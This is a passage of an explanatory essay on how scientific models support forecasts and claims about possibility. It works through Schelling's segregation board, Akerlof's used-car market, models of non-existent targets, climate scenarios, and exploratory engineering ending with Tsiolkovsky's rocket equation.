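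Suppose the drawings leave the material of the rod open, and the workshop is waiting for a delivery of light wooden rods that may not arrive this year. It also has brass rods in stock, each half as heavy as the bob. If we imagine the clock finished as planned, with nothing else changed, it has a wooden rod and a period close to two seconds. But if we learn that the workshop finished the clock this year, we should suspect that it gave up waiting and used brass, which would give a period of about 1.93 seconds. To forecast how a machine will behave if people build it, we have to ask what would lead them to build it and what they would change in order to finish.

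Reading an open conditional as a material one can also mislead. Suppose that the workshop has a 5 per cent chance of finishing the clock, and that a clock built from these drawings would have only a 10 per cent chance of keeping time within the tolerance. The forecast that the clock will keep time within the tolerance if it is finished has a probability of 10 per cent. The material conditional, "either the workshop does not finish the clock or the clock is within the tolerance", has a probability of 95.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the chance that the workshop does not finish. Godfrey-Smith uses a material conditional near the end of his argument, but only to combine it with the information that the real system nearly fits the model. People betting on the clock's accuracy can avoid the confusion by agreeing to cancel the bet if the workshop never finishes.

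People sometimes state an open conditional to keep its antecedent false. If the stunt planner warns that a car crossing at 27 km/h will fall into the Thames when the leaves stand at 40 degrees, the crew will lower the leaves or cancel the jump. The warning has then served its purpose without being tested. The fact that no car fell in neither supports nor refutes it, so the planner and any critic have to judge it by the reasons for accepting it.

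## What toy models and minimal models can teach

The hall clock nearly fits the description of the ideal pendulum, so its owner can expect it to behave nearly as calculated. Some other models don't fit anything real that closely. The economist Thomas Schelling described a city whose residents are coins on a sheet of paper. No actual city is nearly like that, so we can't use the same reasoning to predict how one will behave. Yet social scientists have used Schelling's model for half a century, and philosophers still disagree about what anyone learns from it.

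*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) defines a toy model as an extremely simple, strongly idealised model of some phenomenon, such as segregation. Philosophers call a model minimal if nobody claims that it resembles any particular real system. Schelling's city is a standard example of both. Some philosophers, including Michael Strevens, instead use "minimal" for a model that includes only the factors that make a difference.

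### Schelling's coins

Tan (2022), in *Two epistemological challenges regarding hypothetical modeling*, quotes Schelling's recollection that in the 1960s he wanted to teach his classes how people's interactions could have results nobody intended. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, gives the instructions from Schelling's 1978 book. The reader draws an eight-by-eight grid and scatters dimes and pennies on it, leaving some squares empty. A coin's neighbours are the coins on adjacent squares, including diagonally adjacent ones. The reader might decide that a coin is content if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own type. Each discontented coin then moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, even if this makes other coins discontented, and this continues until every coin is content.

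A row of ten squares is enough to show how this works. Four As and four Bs alternate, with two squares empty. A coin in a row has at most two neighbours, so requiring a third of them to match it means at least one must. A coin with no neighbours counts as discontented. At each step, the leftmost discontented coin that can move to a better square does so.

| Move | The row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B A B · A B A B · |
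| The A in square 1 goes to square 5 | · B A B A A B A B · |
| The B in square 2 goes to square 10 | · · A B A A B A B B |
| The A in square 8 goes to square 2 | · A A B A A B · B B |
| The B in square 4 goes to square 8 | · A A · A A B B B B |

Every coin now has at least one neighbour of its own type, which is all the rule required, but the two types have separated completely. A more mixed row, such as A A B B · A A B B ·, would also have met the rule. The run did not reach such a row because every coin that moved joined its own type. If the rightmost coin moves first instead, the run takes six moves and ends with four Bs followed by four As.

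On the full board, a coin with eight neighbours is content if at least three of them are of its own type. In a random half-and-half mixture, the chance that it has two or fewer is 37/256, so about one such coin in seven is discontented at the start. Sugden wrote a computer program to follow Schelling's instructions and confirmed that sharply segregated boards tend to emerge even when the condition for contentment is weak. He also says that this happens however weak the preference is, but that claim seems too strong. If a coin with eight neighbours needs only one like itself, the chance that it starts out discontented is 1 in 256. On a large board, so few coins would move that the mixture would hardly change.

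The model leaves out most of what a historian of American cities would mention, including incomes, rents, and the banks and landlords who turned people away. Reutlinger and colleagues add that the residents, represented by coins, all know their neighbours' colours and can move whenever they are dissatisfied, and that the city starts as a random mixture, which Chicago and Detroit never were.

### From an imaginary city to a real one

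Sugden, an economist who builds such models himself, admits some doubt about whether he is only playing a game. He finds three claims in Schelling's chapter: that cities are sharply segregated, that many people would rather not be heavily outnumbered by neighbours of another colour, and that this preference causes the segregation. Schelling supported the claim about preferences with everyday observations. At a baseball training camp, for example, a player might happily join a mixed table in the cafeteria but feel self-conscious as the seventh at a table with six players of the other colour.

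Sugden asks how Schelling's board can support the claim about causes, as it is supposed to. With all of Schelling's assumptions listed, the result is that if people came in two colours, lived on a grid and moved by his rule, their cities would segregate. This is a theorem, and we learn nothing from it about a real city such as Detroit.

Sugden finds the same gap in George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from £0 to £2,000, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of £1,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than that, which are worth £500 to them on average. Buyers know this average, so they value a car on offer at £750 and refuse to pay £1,000. At any other price p up to £2,000, the cars on offer are worth an average of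 p/2 to their owners and 3p/4 to buyers, so nobody buys. If the owners knew as little as the buyers, every car could change hands at a price between £1,000 and £1,500.

People do buy used cars, so Akerlof cannot have meant this literally. Sugden takes him to be describing a tendency for bad cars to drive out good ones when sellers know more than buyers. Readers have to make an inductive leap to apply the calculation to real markets, and Sugden thinks they are often entitled to. Someone who finds segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland too, and Sugden suggests that imaginary cities can serve as evidence in the same way.

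Sugden argues that models can support conclusions about the real world to the extent that the worlds they describe are credible, meaning that they could exist given what we know about how the real world works. A modeller's assumptions should fit together and agree with what is known about causes. Sugden compares a credible model to a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but act as such people would. He does not claim to have justified induction, which he says nobody has done.

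The comparison with Cleveland makes Schelling's imaginary cities seem a better guide to real ones than they are. Baltimore and Cleveland share federal housing law, lending practices, the history of migration from the South and much else, so an inference from one to the other can succeed even if nobody has identified what they share or knows why either city segregated. Schelling's board doesn't share this background with real cities, because it has only the causes he put there.

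The similarity between the board's final pattern and the city's is also weak evidence that they have the same cause. A second board, on which the coins have no preferences but a landlord keeps pennies out of the left half, would become segregated too. To tell which board is more like Detroit, someone would have to study how people there came to live where they do. Credibility therefore seems a good reason to investigate a cause but a weak reason to believe that it was the one at work.

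### Isolating a mechanism

The philosopher Uskali Mäki thinks good economic models require less of a leap from model to world. As Sugden explains Mäki's view, a theorist isolates a few causes on paper, much as an experimenter does with laboratory controls. The theorist can falsely assume that nothing else interferes, but must describe the isolated causes correctly. For example, the calculation for a milk bottle falling in a vacuum correctly describes how gravity acts on a real bottle, even though air also affects the real bottle's fall.

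Sugden doubts that Schelling's board fits this description. He asks "just what do we have to seal off" to make a real city like Norwich into a checkerboard. Removing influences from Norwich would not produce a grid of identical squares, so Schelling must have constructed it. Sugden compares the board to the fruit flies that biologists use to study evolution. Biologists chose flies because they breed quickly, not because a fly is a human being with some features removed. They rely on the claim that flies and humans share certain mechanisms of evolution.

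Nancy Cartwright worries instead that a result may come from a model's unrealistic structure and not from the cause that interests the modeller. Economists have few general principles as reliable as Newton's laws, so they often need many special assumptions to derive anything. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, cites her as saying that many models' results do not hold when their assumptions change. He adds that modellers often idealise the very factor they say they are isolating. Schelling's rule is open to this complaint. The cause that interested him was a mild preference, but his rule gives every coin exactly the same preference, and a change in a single neighbour can switch a coin from staying to moving.

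*Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (Sugden 2009) later compared the isolation and credible-worlds views with a third, that modellers only explore concepts and that explanations of real events come afterwards.

### Which assumptions does the result need?

Cartwright's worry is about models in general, but anyone can use robustness analysis to check whether it applies to a particular one.

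In Akerlof's market, suppose that the worst car is worth £500 to its owner instead of nothing, and leave everything else alone. At a price p, the cars on offer are now worth (500 + p)/2 on average to their owners and half as much again to buyers. Buyers are willing to pay as long as

1.5 × (500 + p)/2 ≥ p

which holds for any price up to £1,500. At £1,500 the worse two-thirds of the cars can change hands, while the owners of the best third keep theirs. So the complete collapse of the market depended on some cars being almost worthless, but the disappearance of the good cars did not.

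That result has limits too. If we return to the original range of cars but let buyers value them at more than twice what owners do, every car can sell, including the good ones. Anyone applying the model to a real market should therefore find out how much more buyers value the goods than sellers do. They can probably ignore Akerlof's assumption that traders are indifferent to risk, which he made to keep the algebra simple.

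The threshold matters a great deal on Schelling's board, as the figures of one coin in seven and one in 256 show. The shape of the board's cells probably matters little. Sugden is fairly confident that triangles or hexagons would give similar results to squares, though he says he has no proof. He also points out that such tests only compare models with other models, so they cannot by themselves support a claim about real cities.

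When many models share an assumption, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than a single result. Suppose a sociologist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that mild preferences segregate real cities. If they do, she expects any reasonable model to show it. If they don't, there is still a 40 per cent chance that a model will segregate because of some unrealistic assumption, such as that anyone can afford to move. If she runs one model and it segregates, her confidence should rise from 50 to 71 per cent. She then tries nine more models with boards of different shapes but the same assumption, and they all segregate. Her confidence should stay at 71 per cent, because if the assumption produced segregation on the first board, it would produce it on the others too. If the ten models had unrelated faults, their agreement should raise her confidence above 99.9 per cent. Most families of models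 fall between these cases, usually nearer to the first, because modellers tend to build on one another's work.

### Refuting an impossibility

Grüne-Yanoff thinks that people can learn from Schelling's model even if it represents no real city. He says a person learns from a model when it justifiably changes their confidence in a hypothesis about the world. Before Schelling, he says, many people believed that segregation required racist preferences. Schelling's model produced segregation from a preference not to be in the minority, which many real people have. Anyone who was sure of the old view therefore had reason to doubt it, and a politician who had hoped to end segregation by ending racism had reason to reconsider.

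Another of his examples comes from the psychiatrist George Ainslie. Some psychologists hold that the value people put on a reward falls in inverse proportion to its delay, so that it drops steeply at first. This would explain why people give in to temptation. But it also seems to imply that they would almost always give in, and most addicts eventually overcome their addiction. Ainslie suggested that people treat today's choice as a prediction of their later ones.

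An example with invented numbers shows how that could help. Suppose that a drink tonight is worth 6, a clear head tomorrow is worth 10, and a delay of d days divides a reward's value by 1 + d. Tonight, the drink is worth 6 and the clear head is worth 5, so the drink is more attractive. But someone who expects to make the same choice tonight and on the next three nights will compare the totals. Drinking is worth 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5 and abstaining is worth 5 + 3.3 + 2.5 + 2 = 12.8, so they will abstain. Ainslie accepts that this process of self-prediction cannot be studied in controlled experiments. Still, the model is a reason to be less confident that steep discounting and self-control are incompatible.

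The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli denies that anyone learns about the world from a model that has no link to it. Reutlinger and colleagues cite his related argument that a toy model can help scientists build an accurate one only if they add true information about the target. He has a point about Schelling's model. The claim "No real city segregates unless its people are strongly prejudiced" is about cities, so a board of coins is not a counterexample to it.

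But people usually have a reason for believing such a claim, and here the reason was that an extreme pattern must come from extreme wishes. The coins do refute that general principle. Without it, the claim about cities may still be true, but it needs other support. Schelling wrote that simple demonstrations can discredit propositions that begin "It stands to reason that", though these propositions might still be true. Grüne-Yanoff also says that we learn from such a model only when we combine it with what we already believe, so he and Fumagalli may disagree less than they seem to.

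Tan points out that modellers can also be wrong about what is possible. He argues that perfect information in an economic model, taken literally, would require news to travel instantly, which special relativity forbids. Akerlof's model is easy to repair, because sellers only need to know their own cars better than buyers do, and they can learn that by driving them. The problem is more serious for an inventor who answers "no machine could do this" with a model whose parts could not exist. A separate question is whether a model can represent something merely possible at all.

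### Toy models with a theory behind them

We can learn a good deal more than this from some toy models. Reutlinger and colleagues distinguish embedded toy models, which scientists build within a well-confirmed theory, from autonomous ones, which they build without such a theory. A model of the solar system that contains only the Sun and the Earth is embedded, because an astronomer can use Newton's theory to add the Moon and the other planets and calculate how much difference they make. Jupiter's pull on the Earth, for instance, is always less than a ten-thousandth of the Sun's. The astronomer can therefore use the model to explain why the Earth's actual orbit is close to an ellipse. Reutlinger and colleagues call this how-actually understanding, and they allow it only where the theory can justify the model's idealisations in a way that leaves the explanation at least approximately true.

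Schelling's model is autonomous, in that sociologists have no established theory of cities from which to work out how to add incomes and rents to the board, or how large their effect would be. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model gives only how-possibly understanding, meaning that it explains how segregation could arise but doesn't show whether it did arise that way. They claim only that the usual defences of idealisation fail for some of the best-known autonomous models, not that every autonomous model has this limit.

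A modeller can improve an autonomous model without a theory, but needs data as a guide. In a model by Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko, people have no attribute except money, which they exchange when they meet, much as gas molecules exchange energy when they collide. The model reproduces some broad features of real income distributions, although its people put all their money into every exchange. Later modellers let people save part of their money, and the fit improved.

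Too much realistic detail can make a toy model hard to understand. Anyone can follow Schelling's model with eight coins. Peter Hedström's model of unemployment in the Stockholm area is far more realistic, with 87,924 agents whose ages, marital status and past unemployment come from demographic data, but Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that any researcher can grasp it as a whole.

In *Probing Possibilities*, Gelfert (2019) discusses toy, minimal and exploratory models together. He argues that in all three, modellers may simply set the rules of a small world, and that it would be a mistake to judge the result mainly by how well it fits any particular real system. He thinks such models can help people find out what could exist as well as what does.

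Alan Turing's model of biological patterns, which Gelfert has also written about, shows that decades can pass between a theoretical result and its demonstration in the laboratory. In 1952 Turing calculated that two chemicals that react together and spread at different speeds can form spots or stripes from an almost even mixture. Chemists first produced such a pattern in the laboratory in 1990. Their experiment showed that real chemicals can behave as Turing described, but it did not show that zebras get their stripes this way.

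### Cannot, could and will

Suppose a council plans a new housing estate for two communities. A survey finds that people in both would be content as long as a third of their neighbours were from their own community. An official concludes that the estate cannot become segregated, because nobody wants it to be. Schelling's board is enough to refute this argument, because it shows that a pattern nobody wants can arise. A critic needs no evidence about the estate to make this point, though the estate may still stay mixed.

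To show how a planned estate could become segregated, a planner has to connect Schelling's checkerboard model to that estate. Tenants must be able to transfer, some homes must be empty for them to move into, and people must actually leave when they are outnumbered, not only say in surveys that they would. The planner can investigate these conditions before construction starts by reading the council's rules and studying existing estates. If the council allocates homes by lottery and forbids transfers, Schelling's mechanism cannot operate there, however credible the model is.

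To forecast that the estate will become segregated, the planner needs to know much more, including how strong the effect is and what might counteract it. Given the survey's figure of a third, we would expect about one household in seven to want to move soon after arriving if the council had mixed the tenants at random. If people were content with one similar neighbour in eight, almost nobody would want to move. Rents, schools and the cost of moving could strengthen the effect or cancel it, and rerunning the model on a hexagonal grid won't show which. The best evidence would come from earlier estates with similar tenants and rules, if someone recorded who moved and why over several years.

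## Models of what is merely possible

A planner who models a housing estate before it is built has no estate to compare the model with. From about 2018, philosophers of science argued about whether a model can be about something that does not exist, and how anyone could know that such a model was right.

Massimi (2019), in *Two Kinds of Exploratory Models*, separates models whose target modellers know does not exist from models whose target is only hypothetical. She uses James Clerk Maxwell's nineteenth-century model of the ether to illustrate the first kind, and models of supersymmetric particles, undiscovered partners of known particles that physicists look for at the Large Hadron Collider, to illustrate the second. She argues that both kinds invite people to imagine or conceive of something and provide modal knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is possible or impossible.

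The estate does not quite fit either description. Physicists searching for a supersymmetric particle do not know whether one exists, whereas the council knows that the estate does not exist yet but expects to build it.

### The ether and the three-sex population

To carry light, the ether had to be extremely rigid but also had to let planets pass through without slowing them. Despite these odd requirements, there seemed to be good evidence for it. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in running water and found that the light gained only about 44 per cent of the water's speed. Physicists expected this result if moving water dragged the ether partly along with it. Einstein's special theory of relativity later gave the same figure without an ether.

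In *Models without a Target*, Cassini (2018) concludes that physicists gave up the ether because they no longer needed it, not because any experiment had shown that it did not exist. He thinks the same is generally true of claims that something exists nowhere. For example, biologists know of no species with three sexes, but they have not searched every planet. He therefore objects to calling a model targetless on the ground that its target does not exist.

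Cassini himself holds that every model has a target, which is whatever the modellers set out to represent. They construct the target when they pose a problem, so Maxwell's model was about the ether whether or not the ether existed. A model may still lack a domain of application, meaning actual phenomena to which people can successfully apply it. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised equations for predators and prey in the 1920s, which biologists first used for Mediterranean fish and later for many other animals. The equations' domain of application grew, but their target was always predators and prey. A model of a three-sex population also has a target, but no known domain of application.

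The argument about remote planets is little help with the housing estate, since anyone can walk to the site and see that it is empty. Cassini accepts that people can establish that something is absent from a particular place and time. But his distinction between a model's target and its domain of application is still useful here. The planner's model already has an estate as its target, though its domain of application is empty until somebody builds one. The drawback is that knowing about a target in his sense means knowing only what follows from the model. Whether the model is right about anything else depends on its domain of application, where evidence is lacking.

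### Looking for an actual target

In *Representing Non-actual Targets?*, Verreault-Julien (2022) suggests that many models that seem to be about non-existent things are really about existing ones. He separates what a model depicts from its target, which he takes to be only what people use the model to learn about.

One of his examples is a machine from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. A small vane sits in a gas, and molecules knock it about at random. An axle connects it to a toothed wheel, and a spring-loaded catch, the pawl, lets the wheel turn only one way. It looks as though the random knocks could wind up a weight for ever. However, the pawl is also warm and sometimes bounces up by itself, which lets the wheel slip back. Let ε be the energy needed to lift the pawl over a tooth, T₁ the temperature of the gas, T₂ the temperature of the wheel and pawl, and k Boltzmann's constant, which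 converts temperature to energy. Then

chance of a step forward ∝ e^(−ε/kT₁)

chance of a step back ∝ e^(−ε/kT₂)

If the temperatures in Feynman's model are equal, the wheel is equally likely to turn either way, so on average it does not advance. Weisberg took the model's target to be a perpetual motion machine, which the laws of nature forbid. Verreault-Julien replies that Feynman used the model to explain why the work that actual heat engines can do is limited. British patent examiners reason in a similar way when they reject designs for perpetual motion machines.

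Verreault-Julien treats the Hawk–Dove model in biology in the same way. In its standard version, two animals meet over food worth V. Two hawks fight, and the loser suffers an injury worth −C. Doves share with each other and give way to hawks. If C is greater than V, the population settles at a proportion V/C of hawks, where both types do equally well. With V = 2 and C = 10, a fifth of the animals are hawks, and only one meeting in 25 ends in a fight. No real species consists of hawks and doves in this sense. On Verreault-Julien's reading, the model's target is the restraint of real animals, because John Maynard Smith and George Price wanted to know whether selection among individuals could explain why animals so seldom use their weapons on their own kind.

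What a model is about then depends on its user, as on Giere's later account. If a student only wants to know how a pendulum would swing without friction, calling the target hypothetical seems harmless. It is more of a problem if the student then claims to have learned about a real clock without saying which one.

On one view, facts about existing things make claims about non-existent things true. Nobody has made unbihexium, an element with 126 protons in its nucleus, but physicists can ask whether it would last longer than oganesson, whose known atoms decay in about a millisecond. They have found that nuclei are unusually stable when they contain certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons. Calcium, for example, has 20 protons, a magic number, and has two especially stable forms, with 20 and 28 neutrons. Physicists explain the pattern by the way protons and neutrons fill successive energy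 levels, or shells. If unbihexium would be long-lived, it is because of how protons and neutrons actually behave, so the claim does not need a sample in another possible world to make it true.

This is a sensible account of what makes the claim true, but it does not establish whether the claim is true. 126 is known to be a magic number for neutrons, but theorists disagree about whether it is also magic for protons.

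### Two challenges

Ecologists who studied the marmots of Vancouver Island could correct their model by looking at marmots. The population had fallen by 80 to 90 per cent since the 1980s, to about 70 animals in 1998. In the logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of animals, r their maximum growth rate and K the number that the habitat can support. When N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the population should grow at nearly its maximum rate. The marmots had plenty of food and were still declining. The ecologists found that these marmots are very social, and that when only a few were left they spent more time foraging and had trouble finding mates. The ecologists then changed the model so that growth slows when numbers are very low, and it fitted much better.

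Nobody can do this with a merely possible population, and Tan bases two challenges on that fact. He calls models of such targets hypothetical models. Some of them are wrong about what is possible, so there has to be some way to tell the good ones from the bad.

Tan's surrogacy challenge starts from the idea that models stand in for their targets. Judging how well a model does this requires comparing it with its target, but a merely possible target can't be observed or experimented on. Tan thinks Sugden's credibility test doesn't solve this problem, because applying it involves examining only the model. The evidence for hypothetical models would then differ in kind from the evidence for other models. This seems the milder of his complaints, since historians also rely on different kinds of evidence from chemists, and we don't distrust either group for that reason.

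The reliability challenge is harder to answer. Tan asks what could explain the success of hypothetical models if they are usually right about what is possible. The revised marmot model is accurate because ecologists changed it when it failed to match the marmots. A model of a merely possible population has not been corrected this way, so its accuracy would look like a coincidence.

Tan borrows the form of this argument from the philosophy of mathematics. Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field granted that arithmetic is true, but asked how mathematicians could be so good at getting it right if numbers are abstract objects that never affect anyone. If this can't be explained even in principle, that is a reason to doubt mathematicians' beliefs about numbers. Similarly, Tan thinks a belief based on a hypothetical model might be unjustified even if it happened to be true.

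Several obvious reasons for believing that a model describes a real possibility need justification themselves. Anyone who says that credible models tend to describe real possibilities has to explain why credibility is a good guide, and sometimes it is not. For example, readers easily follow Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, in which people foresee crimes, though foreseeing the future may be impossible. A computer simulation doesn't help if the programmer wrote it from the same equations as the model. Some farm markets behave rather like the perfectly competitive economy of economic theory, which has never existed. Tan accepts this resemblance as some evidence that economists' methods are reliable, but it does not explain why they are.

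Tan allows that a model's success can be explained when the modeller works from a tested theory. Physicists can't correct a model of unbihexium against unbihexium, but they have corrected the theory of nuclear shells against calcium, lead and many other elements. If the model is accurate, that will not be a coincidence, because the same laws apply to all these elements. This seems the best reply to the challenge, but its strength depends on how far the theory must be extended beyond the cases it was tested on. It doesn't help with Schelling's board, which isn't based on a theory of cities.

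Like Verreault-Julien, Tan favours treating hypothetical models as models of actual things. That works for Feynman's wheel because people want to understand real engines. The planner could reinterpret a model of the new estate as a model of tendencies in existing estates, and then test it. But the council asked about the new estate, and the planner would still need a reason to think that it will be like existing ones.

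### Horses, and a bay in a warehouse

Sjölin Wirling's account in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models* (2022) suggests another explanation of how models can be reliable about possibilities, though she was not replying to Tan. She starts from the philosopher Sònia Roca-Royes's view of everyday cases. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a young horse called Joey could jump a 1.3-metre fence. Other horses of his breed and size have jumped fences that high, so the buyer can reasonably conclude that Joey could too. Roca-Royes calls such horses Joey's epistemic counterparts.

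What counts as a counterpart depends on the question. Clover, a mare, has had a foal, but this is no reason to think that Joey, a stallion, could have one. The method also gives no answer when there are no relevant cases to draw on. The highest jump that Sjölin Wirling cites is 2.47 metres, so if the buyer asks about 2.55 metres, no past jump shows whether it is possible.

Scientists often lack counterparts too, and Sjölin Wirling proposes that they build them. Engineers who want to know whether a plan for storing fresh water could disturb the ecosystem of San Francisco Bay should test the plan before trying it on the bay, and they can do so with a hydraulic scale model. They have to get the salt levels, tides and river flows right, but can ignore the water's surface tension. If the disturbance occurs in the model, and the model is similar to the bay in the ways that matter, they may conclude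 that it could occur in the bay.

This explains how the model could be reliable, because engineers can measure the bay and adjust the model until its tides match. But the bay exists, and only the disturbance is hypothetical. Sjölin Wirling limits her claim to possibilities for actual systems, so it does not cover a three-sex population.

It may cover more unbuilt things than it first appears to, because people can often restate a question about something that does not exist as a question about things that do. She mentions scientists who ask whether they could use elephant DNA to bring back the woolly mammoth. They can study elephants even though there are no mammoths. The clockmakers can likewise ask whether the brass and wood in their workshop could be made into a clock that keeps time, and they know of many such clocks made from similar brass and wood.

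The proposal is weaker for new kinds of machine. The buyer knows that a horse's size matters to its jumping and its colour does not, because people have watched many horses jump. Engineers may not know which similarities matter for a new kind of machine, and Sjölin Wirling admits that this is hard to judge when data and theory are scarce.

Clover's jump shows that a real horse can clear a 1.3-metre fence. In a simulation, clearing the fence only means that a number has passed a threshold, which could happen because the programmer made the horse's legs too strong.

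### Possible for all anyone knows

"It is possible" can mean that nothing we know rules something out, which philosophers call epistemic possibility. It can also mean that something could have been the case, regardless of what anyone knows, which they call objective possibility. One common standard for objective possibility is consistency with the laws of nature.

Something can be epistemically possible without being objectively possible, and vice versa. In 1600 a perpetual motion machine was possible for all anyone knew, but it has always been impossible under the laws of nature. The cup on someone's desk could have broken this morning, though its owner can see that it did not. Tan's challenges concern objective possibility, but physicists who say that supersymmetric particles may exist usually mean that they have not ruled them out. Further experiments could rule them out without any change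 in the laws of nature.

An engineer who says that a planned machine might explode should say whether she has worked out a way in which it would explode, which is a fault in the design, or only can't rule an explosion out. In the second case she has reported a gap in her knowledge, which she might close by learning more about the machine without changing its design.

The philosopher Gregor Betz has studied forecasts of this kind in climate science, where scientists often cannot put a reliable probability on a future climate. A scenario is a verified possibility if they can show that it is consistent with everything they know, and it is refuted if they can show that it is not. Many of the scenarios that people have described are neither verified nor refuted. A coastal town that treats the worst verified possibility as the worst case ignores all of these unresolved scenarios.

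A range of verified possibilities is not a probability distribution. Suppose a team runs 20 simulations of sea level in 2100, each verifying one possible outcome, and the results range from a rise of 0.3 metres to 1.1 metres. The 15 runs that assume ice melts slowly all give a rise of less than 0.6 metres, and the five that assume fast melting give a greater rise. If the team treats the share of runs as a probability, it will report a 75 per cent chance of a rise below 0.6 metres. A second team makes five slow runs and 15 fast ones, finds the same range, and by the same method reports 25 per cent. The two figures differ only because the teams chose different numbers of slow and fast runs, and neither team has learned anything about how likely fast melting is.

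More simulations cannot narrow the range. A twenty-first run would widen it if the result were 1.5 metres and leave it unchanged if the result were 0.7. To lower the upper limit, scientists need evidence that rules out the higher figures, such as measurements of how fast ice sheets can slide into the sea.

Betz also points out a difficulty for the whole approach. Climate models rely on assumptions that scientists know to be false, such as treating the air in a box many kilometres wide as if it had a single temperature. A simulation based on such assumptions is inconsistent with what scientists know, so strictly speaking it does not verify a possibility. Betz has explored whether climate models could count as imperfect versions of Sugden's credible worlds. That would help only if scientists had some reason to think that the false assumptions do not produce the result, which is the problem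 of de-idealisation again.

### Targets that will exist later

Tan's reliability challenge depends on the target being inaccessible even in principle. If the council goes ahead with the estate, the planner can compare it with the model in a few years. That will be too late to improve this forecast, but the planner may have forecast other estates in the same way, some of which now have tenants. If forecasters change their methods when a forecast fails, their later models benefit from comparisons that came too late for the earlier ones. The later models' reliability then has the same sort of explanation as the marmot model's.

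The chemist Dmitri Mendeleev's predictions show that a record of success is valuable but can easily mislead. In 1871 he predicted an undiscovered element below aluminium in his periodic table, with a density about 5.9 times that of water. Four years later Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium and measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer one gave 5.9. Chemists soon found two more of his predicted elements, scandium and germanium. In the early 1900s Mendeleev also proposed an element much lighter than hydrogen that he thought made up the ether, but nobody has found it.

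Mendeleev could estimate gallium's properties from those of the known elements around it in the table. The ether element would have lain beyond the light end of the table, where he had neighbours on one side only. His correct predictions for gaps such as gallium's were therefore poor evidence for his forecast about the ether. Similarly, a planner's correct forecasts for ten small estates in one city are poor evidence for a forecast about a new town of 50,000 people.

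The record also covers only what people later built. If the council cancels every estate that the planner expects to become segregated, the planner will eventually learn how often estates forecast to stay mixed did so, but not whether any of the cancelled estates would have stayed mixed.

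## Calculating what an unbuilt machine would do

A planner can study earlier estates, and Mendeleev could study the elements around a gap in his table. An engineer designing a new kind of machine may have nothing similar to study, but she can still calculate some of what it would do from laws that apply to every machine. To judge her work before anyone builds the machine, we have to separate what she specifies in her drawings from what she predicts the machine would do.

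### Plans and records

The clock workshop's drawings specify a rod 0.994 metres long. If the finished rod measures 0.95 metres, the workshop has made a mistake, and nobody will correct the drawings to match. But if an insurer's inventory lists that rod as 0.994 metres long, the inventory is wrong. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe explained the idea in 1957 with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The two lists may be identical, but if the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas a mismatch with the detective's list is a mistake in the record.

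*Models in Science and Engineering* (Poznic, 2017) applies this idea to a device on which human cells grow. Dan Huh's group at the University of Pennsylvania built a small chip with three parallel chambers, the middle one divided by an elastic, porous membrane. To model a lung, the researchers grow cells from the lung's air sacs on one side of the membrane, facing air, and cells from blood vessels on the other, facing liquid. They apply and release a vacuum in the outer chambers to stretch and relax the membrane, so the tissue moves as it does in breathing. The same movement imitates the gut when the chip holds cells from the intestine.

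The researchers follow written protocols to make the chip. If the membrane comes out too stiff, they fix the chip, because it is supposed to match the plan. They also use the finished chip to represent a lung, for example to study how a drug affects fluid build-up. If the chip follows the protocols but its cells react differently from a patient's, they have to change the chip, and probably the protocols too. Poznic argues that philosophers who discuss only representation miss half of what engineers do with models.

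A design is not wrong just because nothing matches it yet, any more than a shopping list is wrong before the shopping is done. The same is true of descriptions of the "biological machines" that some tissue engineers hope to make, which would be living tissue with functions that no natural organ has.

However, this defence covers only the plan's instructions. The clock drawings also give a period of 2.000 seconds. If the workshop follows every instruction and the period is 1.9 seconds, somebody has miscalculated. The rod length is an instruction, but the period is a prediction and has to match the clock. An inventor who answers doubts about a machine's performance by saying that it is only a design is treating a prediction as an instruction.

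### What Tsiolkovsky could calculate

The engineer Eric Drexler used the term "exploratory engineering" for calculating from known physical laws the abilities of machines that nobody can build yet. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) gives several examples. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics allow people to write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Alan Turing worked out what computers could and could not do in the 1930s, several years before engineers built them.

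Spaceflight is the clearest case. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published his equation for rockets in 1903, 54 years before the first satellite. A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backwards. If it throws out 1 per cent of its mass at 4.4 kilometres per second, the rest of the rocket must gain about 1 per cent of that speed, or 44 metres per second, because momentum is conserved. Throwing out 1 per cent of what remains adds another 44. Adding up many very small steps of this kind gives

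Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the total gain in speed, v_e the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, m₀ the mass at the start and m₁ the mass at the end.

A rocket needs a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second to reach a low orbit. Roughly 7.8 of this is orbital speed, and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance on the way up. A good engine that burns hydrogen and oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The mass ratio m₀/m₁ must be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, so at most 12 per cent of the launch mass can reach orbit. With kerosene, the exhaust speed is about 3.3 kilometres per second and the ratio is 17. With an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, the ratio would be about 12,000.

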